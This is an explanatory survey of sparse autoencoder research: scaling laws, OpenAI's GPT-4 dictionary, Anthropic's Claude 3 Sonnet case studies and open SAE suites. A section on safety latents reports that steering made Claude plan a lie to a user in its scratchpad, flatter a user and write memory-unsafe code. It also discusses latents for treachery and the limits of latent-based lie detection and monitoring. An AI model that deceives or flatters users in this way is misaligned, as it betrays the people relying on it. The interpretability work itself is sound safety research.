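- JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Benjamin Erichson and colleagues gave the function that name in 2019. Glen Taggart tried it in SAEs in 2024 under the name ProLU, and Rajamanoharan's group developed the version with learned thresholds that later work uses.
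- BatchTopK, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. A complicated token can then use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer, as long as the average is $k$.

In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and about as well as Gated SAEs. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Anthropic repeated part of the comparison and found that TopK and Gated SAEs both gave a significant benefit, with little difference between them.

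Letting the number of active latents vary, as BatchTopK does, may matter less for reconstruction. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) compared TopK with BatchTopK on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 active latents, TopK explained 68.1 percent of the variance and BatchTopK explained 68.0 percent.

As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, removing the shrinkage does not by itself mean that the SAE finds the true concepts.

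### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They split the SAE's parameters 512 ways across processors and wrote code that skips most of the multiplications by zero. A naive implementation could be ten times slower at this size. They still ran short of compute and stopped training while the SAE was improving.

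To measure how much information the SAE lost, researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The loss was large: GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute.

The same SAE looks much better on the measure that Bricken and colleagues used, where it recovers 98.2 percent. That measure uses zeroed activations as its baseline. Zeroing a residual stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. High percentages on this measure are therefore weak evidence of how much of a model's behaviour other SAEs preserve.

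OpenAI's team also tested quality without relying on reconstruction. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as telling whether a review is positive or which language a text is in, and looked for the single latent that best solved each task. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better. Removing a latent also had fairly narrow effects. By the team's measure, it affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of possible next-token predictions, compared with 60 percent for removing one coordinate of the residual stream.

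Increasing the number of active latents made individual latents harder to describe by simple patterns of tokens, but improved results on the classification tasks. With 512 latents active in a 768-dimensional space, most of these trends reversed, because many latents were active on a large share of tokens and the dictionary was no longer sparse.

Overly broad descriptions also become a more serious source of error as the dictionary grows, because latents in larger dictionaries respond to narrower things. In an earlier study, one unit responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored well. The score depended mostly on whether a description covered the cases where the unit was active, and too little on cases where the description applied but the unit was inactive. Checking properly for those inactive cases with GPT-4 was too expensive for OpenAI to do at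 scale.

The team inspected latents by hand and found more complex ones in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. But the team also quickly found latents relevant to safety in a 131,072-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small, such as ones for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Forcing a profanity latent to negative values made the model swear much less.

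These are informal observations about selected latents. The team also looked at random examples of activating text and reported that many GPT-4 latents still responded to unrelated things. They trained the SAE on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### A law for reconstruction error

Like Anthropic, OpenAI found that error falls as a power law in compute, but questioned whether error is the right thing to optimise. A larger dictionary has more ways to choose its active latents, so it can pass on more information about each activation even if $k$ stays the same. With 32 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary adds about 32 bits. Lower error may therefore reflect this extra information rather than better concepts. In the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent and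 reconstruct them all with $k = 1$, without explaining anything.

The team therefore also trained SAEs until they stopped improving and fitted a law for the error at that point. It depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 0 means perfect reconstruction. For GPT-4, the first exponent has $\gamma = -0.042$, $\beta_n = -0.017$, $\beta_k = 0.26$ and $\alpha = -0.50$. In the second, $\eta$ is $-0.085$ and $\zeta$ is $-1.32$. At $k = 32$ the formula reduces to about

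$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but adding latents does not reduce the second, which sets a minimum error. The table gives the total error calculated from the fitted law for two values of $k$.

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1.05 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
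| 1.07 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The row for a billion latents extrapolates the law far beyond the dictionaries OpenAI trained. The row for 16.8 million latents is also a prediction, because OpenAI's largest SAE did not finish training.

At $k = 32$, doubling the dictionary reduces the part of the error above the floor by about 11 percent, and halving that part takes about 70 times as many latents. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million therefore multiplies the data by about 23 and the compute by about 3,000, while lowering the error from 0.42 to 0.30.

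Even this probably understates how much training larger dictionaries need. If data grows more slowly than the number of latents, larger dictionaries have fewer training examples per latent. A tenfold larger dictionary would have about 45 percent as many per latent. OpenAI's team noted that this trend must eventually break down.

The floor is surprising because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything. One possible explanation is that activations contain parts with little or no structure, which a dictionary can describe only very inefficiently. When SAEs were trained on random noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's residual stream, the error fell with dictionary size $n$ as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for real activations. If activations contain some noise, the error from that noise would fall so slowly that it would look like a floor over the range of sizes that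 are practical to test.

The law comes from a single layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it holds elsewhere, using 844 published SAEs for all 68 layers of two open Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied by layer and was related to the geometry of the activations, including their intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of independent ways an activation can vary near a given point). This geometry predicted the results for layers left out of the fit better than a layer's depth did.

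Zaher and colleagues had only two dictionary sizes in most layers, too few to estimate an error floor. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets whose geometry they controlled. In these datasets, higher intrinsic dimension was associated with slower improvement, and greater curvature was associated with higher error at the largest dictionary size. OpenAI's exponents are therefore unreliable for estimating the cost of covering every layer of a model.

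### The effect of a larger subject model

Gao and colleagues also isolated the effect of model size. They trained SAEs with the same method on increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and kept 32 latents active throughout.

Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. So part of the difficulty of scaling comes from the subject model. Nothing suggested that the method stops working above some size, which was one of the concerns Anthropic set out to test on Claude.

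The result is good evidence about cost, but it doesn't show whether larger models contain concepts that smaller ones lack, because two models can have the same reconstruction error and represent quite different things. OpenAI did not repeat its search for interesting latents across the series in the same controlled way, so its remarks about GPT-4's more complex latents can't answer the question either.

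Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's experiment on its private models, but they can run similar ones on open models. Koriagin and colleagues at Yandex and T-Tech did so while studying something else. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents, 32 of them active, on three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The SAEs explained at most 79.6 percent of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. This matches OpenAI's finding that a dictionary of a given size does worse on a larger model. However, the Qwen models are far smaller than GPT-4, and the researchers did only one training run per setting.

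### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues also checked how complete their dictionaries were by choosing families of concepts and looking for a latent for each concept. They gave Claude a prompt with the concept's name, took the five most active latents, and had Claude describe what each latent responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept.

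Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports finding latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in its 34-million-latent dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain the information when a concept has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify the concept together. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But there would be no single latent that someone could monitor or steer for that concept.

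To see which concepts were missing, the team took 100 to 200 examples from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, while rare ones seldom did. A concept had a 50 percent chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This relationship held for all three dictionaries and was similar across the four categories.

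For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, the threshold is

$$\frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 83 mentions per billion tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

Anthropic has not published the width of Claude's residual stream, but a width of 8,192 gives a sense of the size. Each latent has 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights, so a billion latents need about

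$$10^9 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

parameters, or 16 trillion, for one layer. At two bytes each they would take up 33 terabytes. If 65 percent of the latents died, as in Anthropic's largest run, reaching a billion live ones would take nearly three times as many parameters.

Training data would also have to grow. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if the data must include each concept a fixed number of times, the amount needed is proportional to the number of latents the SAE learns. Compute then grows with the square of the dictionary size. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would multiply compute by about 7,000 if the same share of latents were dead, or by about 1,500 if data grew at OpenAI's slower rate.

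Anthropic's team thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Doing so in every layer would take much more compute than training the model took. The doubt that the Conjecture team and Anthropic had raised before 2024 was therefore partly justified. SAEs find many interpretable features in large models, but a complete list is out of reach with the methods Anthropic used.

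The SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's own, so the team could not tell whether a concept must be common in the model's training data or only in the SAE's for the SAE to find it. If only the SAE's data matters, researchers could train a smaller dictionary on text about the subject they care about and find rare concepts with much less compute. That would especially help safety researchers, since unusual forms of deception may seldom appear in ordinary text.

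### Features that use up latents

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple explanation for the link with frequency and a reason it might fail in larger dictionaries.

In their simplest model, each feature is either present at full strength or absent, and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, leaving it out costs $p_i$ on average, while giving it a latent costs only the sparsity penalty, $\lambda p_i$. The saving is

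$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

so an SAE with $N$ latents should spend them on the $N$ most common features. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss also follows one and falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The $\alpha$ here is unrelated to the one in OpenAI's law.

Some features, which Michaud and colleagues call feature manifolds, do not fit this picture because they take up more than one dimension. A cyclic concept, such as the day of the week, can form a circle in activation space. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents, but it can lower its loss a little further by using dozens, each for a narrow arc. If the concept is common enough, adding another latent to its circle may reduce the loss more than learning a rare concept would.

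The outcome depends on how quickly extra latents stop helping. Suppose the error on each manifold falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when it has $m$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found keeps pace with the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many of an SAE's 100 million latents that the SAE found just 3 million features.

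Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues could not measure either exponent in a language model. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss. If real features are like that, manifolds may cause little trouble.

Anthropic's data on Claude is also somewhat reassuring. As the number of live latents rose from 1 million to 12 million, the frequency threshold fell just as fast. It should have fallen more slowly if common manifolds had been taking a growing share of the latents. The problem could still appear in larger dictionaries, since in the simulation it became severe only when $N$ was large.

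### Training on fewer activations

Both companies suggested reducing the compute needed for larger dictionaries with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the SAE. Koriagin and colleagues reduced the storage needed for activations. An activation from Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8 kilobytes, so storing 1.28 billion of them takes about 9.5 terabytes.

They proposed storing a smaller set of activations and training on it repeatedly. They ran 96 experiments on one layer of the Llama model, using SAEs with between 16,000 and 128,000 latents. They varied the number of different activations while keeping total training fixed. As that number increased, explained variance rose quickly and then levelled off. An SAE with 16,000 latents did almost as well after 64 passes over 20 million activations as after one pass over 1.28 billion. The 20 million activations took up about 153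 gigabytes.

Across the grid, the method cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 while keeping explained variance within half a percentage point of the best result. It also worked on other layers, on the Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU, and on mathematical text and Python code. The method reduces storage and the computation needed to run the language model, but not the computation needed to train the SAE, which still has to process the same total number of activations. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure how much time the method saves.

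The experiments, which used an open model, also independently support the shape of OpenAI's law, with diminishing returns towards a limit. At the largest training budget, doubling the dictionary raised explained variance by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, with smaller gains at larger sizes. The fitted curve levels off at 76 percent, which corresponds to an error floor of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4 with the same number of active latents. The two floors are not closely comparable because the layers, data and activation scaling differed.

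The savings may be much smaller for dictionaries as large as OpenAI's. At the largest training budget, the number of different activations needed grew in proportion to the dictionary, at roughly 1,200 per latent. If that ratio held for OpenAI's 16.8 million latents, over 100 times more than the largest dictionary tested, the SAE would need about 20 billion different activations. That is about half of the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used.

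Storing fewer activations also makes rare concepts harder to find, though missing them would barely lower explained variance. If tokens were independent, a concept with frequency $p$ would be absent from a set of $U$ activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once per billion tokens and a set of 20 million activations, that probability is about 98 percent, and repeating the set 64 times does not change it.

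## What the features of Claude 3 Sonnet showed

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is mostly case studies of single latents from the three Claude dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using in May 2024. For the latents they examined most closely, they checked whether the text contained the concept a latent was said to represent when that latent was active, and whether changing the latent changed the model's output as they would expect from its description.

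The second check relied on steering. The team set the steering strength as a multiple of the highest value the latent had reached on the SAE's training data, and applied it at every token. They usually had to exceed that value to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related latents are normally active together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token. Steering therefore shows what a direction can make the model do under unnatural conditions, which may differ from the direction's effect in ordinary use.

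### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known latent comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Claude 3 Opus, another model in the same family, rated how well about 1,000 activating passages matched a description of the latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It consistently rated passages that strongly activated the latent as good matches, and its ratings fell as activation weakened.

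It is harder to measure whether the latent responds every time the bridge comes up. As a basic check, the team tested it on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every case this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

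When the team set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic later let the public try this version as Golden Gate Claude. The team had worked out what the latent represented from passages where it was active, then steered it in conversations where it was not, so the steering result is separate evidence for their interpretation.

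The name of the Golden Gate Bridge latent fits only its strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, estimates from Anthropic's plot that strong activations make up less than 10 percent of the cases in which the latent is active. In the median case, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This hardly matters for steering, but it is a problem for monitoring. For example, a monitor that went off whenever the code-error latent was active would mostly give false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

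Templeton and colleagues had already responded to this kind of worry, noting that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that rounding weak ones down to zero made latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that weak activations still matter when tracing a computation. For example, if a later feature combines the bridge with positive sentiment, understanding only the strong bridge activations isn't enough to explain what that later feature does when the bridge activations are weak.

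### Errors and functions in code

A latent for a famous bridge could simply reflect a set of associated words. The team looked for something closer to understanding in computer code, where correctness can be defined exactly.

One latent was active on a short Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled "rihgt". The same misspelling activated it in C and Scheme, but not in walking directions written in English, so it does not simply detect typos. It also responded to division by zero, adding text to a number and writing to an invalid memory address. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

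*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the effects of steering a code error feature in both directions. When the feature was set to 3 times its maximum activation on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When it was set to −5 times its maximum on code with a typo, Claude gave the result that the correct code would have produced. With the same negative setting and a prompt that ended with a new line for code, Claude rewrote the function without the typo, although this result depended on small details of the prompt.

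Another latent is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on the name "bar" if that function adds its two inputs, but not if it multiplies them. This also holds when the operation happens in another function. If "bar" only calls "foo", the latent is active on "bar" when "foo" adds, but not when "foo" multiplies. The team set the latent to 5 times its maximum and asked Claude for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

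These are the most convincing case studies because the team tested the obvious simpler descriptions and could not confirm them. The code-error latent was also the only clear example the team had found of a code latent that worked across very different languages. Latents for Python syntax carried over to some extent to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

### Are the latents just neurons?

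Templeton and colleagues checked whether their residual-stream SAE was only rediscovering individual neurons from earlier layers, which would make it unnecessary. For a random subset of latents in the 1-million-latent dictionary, they computed the correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of these latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team looked at a random set of these latent-neuron pairs and saw almost no resemblance in meaning.

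*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reads the same number the opposite way and calls 0.3 remarkably high. Suppose the model has 240,000 earlier neurons, a guess based on GPT-3's design, and the test uses 100,000 tokens. The correlation between two unrelated quantities then has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

and the largest of 240,000 such correlations would be only about 0.015. A simulation in the post likewise stayed below 0.02.

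Both readings are defensible because they concern different questions. Correlations well above chance are unsurprising, since neurons and latents respond to the same text and the neurons help produce the residual stream that the SAE takes as input. But a correlation of 0.3 means the neuron accounts for only 9 percent ($0.3^2$) of the variation in the latent, so it could not replace the latent.

In an automated interpretability test with Claude 3 Opus, 100 random latents scored significantly higher on average than 100 random neurons. Random latents also did better on the 0-to-3 scale. This comparison deserves more weight than the individual examples because nobody chose the latents for being interesting. It also agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

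*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that latents are also more monosemantic than neurons in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of open models that relate images to text. In one set of tests, the average score was modestly higher for latents, at 0.50 to 0.54, than for neurons, at 0.48.

### Deception, flattery, bias and dangerous content

To find latents relevant to safety, the team usually gave Claude a prompt about a topic and read the automated descriptions of the most active latents. If latents for punctuation or common words obscured the relevant ones, the team kept only those that were active on several related prompts and inactive on a contrasting one.

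The search turned up latents for security flaws in code, racist abuse, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons and AI systems that turn against people. The table lists four of the steering tests.

| Latent | Setting (times maximum) | Task | Usual output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Write C code that copies a string | Reserves enough memory and later frees it | Reserves one byte too few and never frees it |
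| Awareness of gender bias in jobs | 5 | Complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" | Some endings with "she", some with "he" | Endings with "she", and a remark that most nurses have been women |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Respond to a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | Explains that the saying is old | Calls the user an unmatched genius |
| AI assistant | −2 | Answer "Who are you?" | An AI made by Anthropic | A person who is here to help |

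Setting the secrecy latent to 5 times its maximum activation made Claude use a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering, to plan a lie to the user. Setting a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made Claude alternate between racist abuse and attacks on itself for producing it. Steering can also make a model produce material it has been trained to refuse. The team stressed that none of these results show how Claude behaves without steering.

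Readers can infer more from the names of these latents than the evidence supports. The passages that most strongly activate the latent for treacherous turns include complaints about companies that change their terms after a takeover and about prosecutors who break their word. Those for "biding time" include lines about characters waiting for revenge. Claude needs a representation of treachery to understand fiction well, so having one doesn't make it treacherous. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

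### Asking Claude to forget a word

The case study closest to real deception used one conversation, in which a user asks Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this because the word remains in the text it is processing, but without steering, Claude claims to have forgotten it.

The team found a latent for internal conflict among those active just before Claude's final reply. This latent is typically active on passages about people in a dilemma. When the team set it to twice its maximum before the reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget information. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

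The team thought the case showed an advantage of a method that needs no labels, since they might not have predicted that a latent for internal conflict would be involved. The case is much weaker as a test of lie detection. The team tried only one kind of prompt, and Claude's false claim may have come from a habit of going along with requests rather than an attempt to mislead. They also didn't report how often the latent is active when Claude is telling the truth, which anyone using it as a warning sign would need to know.

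### How Claude represents itself

The team also asked Claude about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?". They discarded latents that were equally active for questions about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped, people who insincerely say they are fine, fictional characters who realise they are fictional, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity.

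The team favoured the interpretation that Claude's idea of an AI assistant draws on stories about AI, but warned against taking the list as evidence of malicious goals or consciousness. Claude might use a latent about dangerous AI when it explains that it has been trained to be harmless, and latents about emotion when it says that it has no emotions.

The AI assistant latent in the table gives firmer evidence, because lowering its activation changed how Claude described itself. The SAE's training text contained no conversations in Claude's chat format, so the SAE must have learned this latent from ordinary dialogue. The latent was also robustly active in chats, which suggests that fine-tuning built Claude's persona partly from something the model already represented.

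### A comparison with steering from a few examples

Researchers can steer a model without an SAE by collecting passages that contain a concept and passages that don't, subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's, and adding the resulting direction to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts they had already steered successfully with a latent. For each concept, they used only as many examples as they had needed to find the latent, which was one or two positive examples with matching negative ones, and they adjusted the steering strength by hand.

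The simpler method worked about as well as the latent in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent produced useful changes. The team couldn't interpret any of the simpler directions from the text that most strongly activated them.

This test favoured the SAE. The team chose the seven cases because latents had already succeeded in them, so the test could not reveal a concept for which only the simpler method worked. The simpler method also had only a few examples to learn from, while the SAE had been trained on a huge number of activations. Templeton and colleagues said the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples. They saw SAEs as mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

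*Scaling Monosemanticity* states that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". It claims only that many seem plausibly useful. It also doesn't treat the existence of such features as surprising, since Claude's training text contains many descriptions of lying, flattery and killer robots.

Stephen Casper thought this fell well short of what Anthropic should have done. On the day the work appeared, he wrote in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that it contained brilliant experiments but relied on hand-picked demonstrations and did not properly compare SAEs with other ways of changing a model. He wanted a test that starts from a fixed list of changes to the model's behaviour, makes them with an SAE and compares the results with fine-tuning and other methods. He had made ten predictions about the paper before it appeared, and judged that it met only the three least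 demanding. The few-shot comparison answers a small part of his criticism, but it uses cases that Anthropic chose after seeing its own method succeed.

### Limitations the team acknowledged

The SAE's training data contained neither chats nor images, but Anthropic considered this mismatch with Claude's actual use superficial. The latents still worked on both, which gave the team some hope that SAEs could detect dangers in unfamiliar situations. The unsafe-code latent, for instance, was active both on general discussion of security flaws and on code that contained them.

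*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the lack of a way to evaluate a dictionary of latents as a serious problem. When the team replaced the L1 penalty with a different penalty, the measurements they normally relied on improved, but the latents became harder to interpret, and they did not know why.

Using a single layer caused another problem, which the team called cross-layer superposition. Little in training pushes a model to keep a feature within one layer, so the model may build it up over several. Studying the residual stream helps capture what earlier layers contributed, but an SAE at the middle layer misses what later layers add. The team used latents to trace how Claude arrived at answers, such as its answer to a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, but they found no interesting intermediate steps for some prompts. They suspected those steps took place before or after the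 middle layer.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream from every layer of a model. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, but a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could change from one token or prompt to another. An SAE trained on only one layer could therefore find a concept in one sentence and miss it in the next. The problem may be smaller in a model like Claude, because latents stayed active across more layers in larger models.

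Even a complete dictionary of features would leave much of the model unexplained. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, probably has its own form of superposition, with many functions spread over the same components. Templeton and colleagues also worried that overlapping features create spurious connections between parts of the network, which would make its computations hard to follow. They were fairly convinced that features and superposition were useful ideas, but said the theory had not been tested much and that feature manifolds were quite plausible.

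### What was new

Some of these results were impossible with the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues had studied, whatever the size of the dictionary.

- To recognise that "bar" adds because it calls "foo", a model has to look up one definition and then another. A one-layer transformer moves information between tokens only once, so it has little chance of following such a chain.
- The one-layer model took only text as input, so nobody could have asked whether its latents respond to pictures.
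- It had learned only to predict text from a public collection. It had no fine-tuning as an assistant and therefore no assistant persona to study.

These results require a model with several layers, image inputs and chat training, and models much smaller than Claude can have all three. However, a small model may not understand code well enough to have a latent for code errors as general as Claude's. That is a plausible effect of scale, but the Claude study did not include a smaller model to test it.

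Other results were new mainly because nobody had looked for them before. Researchers could have used a small model, several dictionaries and a count of words to find how the dictionary size needed to include a concept depends on how common the concept is. The comparison with few-shot steering would work on any model that can be steered. Finding latents for offensive language did not require Claude either, since Gao and colleagues soon found one for profanity in GPT-2 small.

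It is harder to tell whether latents that respond to one concept in many languages result from model size or from training data. The one-layer model's latents for Arabic and Hebrew script are much simpler, but its training data contained very little Arabic. A small model trained on more languages might have learned to connect words that mean the same thing in different languages.

### Why the 2023 and 2024 studies are hard to compare

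Anthropic's two studies differ in several ways besides model size. Any of these could change which latents an SAE finds, so the difference in their results may have another cause.

| | One-layer study, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model's training | Text prediction | Text prediction, then fine-tuning as an assistant |
| Activations studied | 512 neurons | Residual stream at the middle layer |
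| Latents | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 | 1.0 million to 33.6 million |
| Text used for the SAE | The Pile | A mixture similar to Claude's own training text |

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compares SAEs trained on the residual stream, the neuron output and the attention output of the same layer, and reports that they capture different features.

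Dictionary size also affects which concepts a dictionary captures, independently of model size. In the Claude study, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the smallest has no counterpart. All three were trained on the same model, so the model's size can't explain the difference. Dictionary size may also explain why Bricken and colleagues missed some concepts with 4,096 latents.

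Many of the most interesting latents came from the smallest Claude dictionary, including those for code errors, addition, secrecy, internal conflict, honesty and the AI assistant. Finding them did not require a dictionary of 34 million latents, but even the smallest one had eight times as many latents as the largest in the 2023 study.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) has the same difficulty. It compares Pythia-70M with Mamba-130M, a model of a different design, using dictionaries with 64 latents per residual stream dimension for Pythia but only 16 for Mamba. The paper acknowledges that this could affect the comparison but argues that the pattern in Mamba is too distinctive for dictionary size to explain. Using the same ratio for both models would have been more convincing. Anthropic's two studies would also be easier to compare if their dictionaries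 matched. One could train a million latents on the residual stream of a small model, using the same text as for Claude, and run the same searches.

The way Anthropic selected its examples adds to the uncertainty. It chose the introductory examples because they were easy to interpret, usually displayed only the text that activated a latent most strongly, and picked the images by hand. These examples show that such latents exist, but not how common they are or whether another training run would find them again.

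*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* attempted a rough answer to the last question. Of 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic listed from its smallest dictionary, only 7 had a recognisable counterpart among those listed from the largest. However, both published lists are selections, so a latent missing from the second may still be in the largest dictionary.

Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic kept the model's weights private and withheld its size for safety and competitive reasons. They could browse the latents and the text that activated them on Anthropic's website, but without the model's size, outsiders can't tell how much larger Claude is than the models in other studies, or plot any property of its latents against model size. A commenter on *EIS XIII* defended Anthropic's priorities by arguing that independent researchers could do some of the experiments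 Casper wanted but "can't run the scaling experiment", which was true for Claude but not for open models.

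## Open autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, and the findings they reproduced

To check Anthropic's findings on Claude 3 Sonnet, outside researchers needed a fairly capable model with public weights and a set of SAEs for it. They had both by August 2024, three months after the Claude study, when *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) described more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A group at Fudan University followed in October with *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

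Researchers then trained SAEs on larger models. In December 2024, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues at Goodfire offered API access to Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE (*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, 2024), and the company later published the SAE itself. By April 2025 Goodfire had also released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, these were the first SAEs published for a model of that scale. The newest large suites are *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

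The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Suite | Maker | Subject models | Layers | Latents per SAE | Training tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind (company) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | 16,384 to 1.05 million | 4 to 16 billion |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind (company) | Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 131,072 | 8 billion |
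| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32,768 and 131,072 | — |
| Llama 3.3 SAE | Goodfire (company) | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | 65,536 | — |
| DeepSeek R1 SAEs | Goodfire (company) | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Includes layer 37 | — | — |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind (company) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | — |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba (company) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | — |

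The widest Gemma dictionaries cover only a few layers of each model. EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the Pythia models, has released SAEs for Llama models too. The Fudan group added a suite for a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and anyone can browse the suite through Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* (2025).

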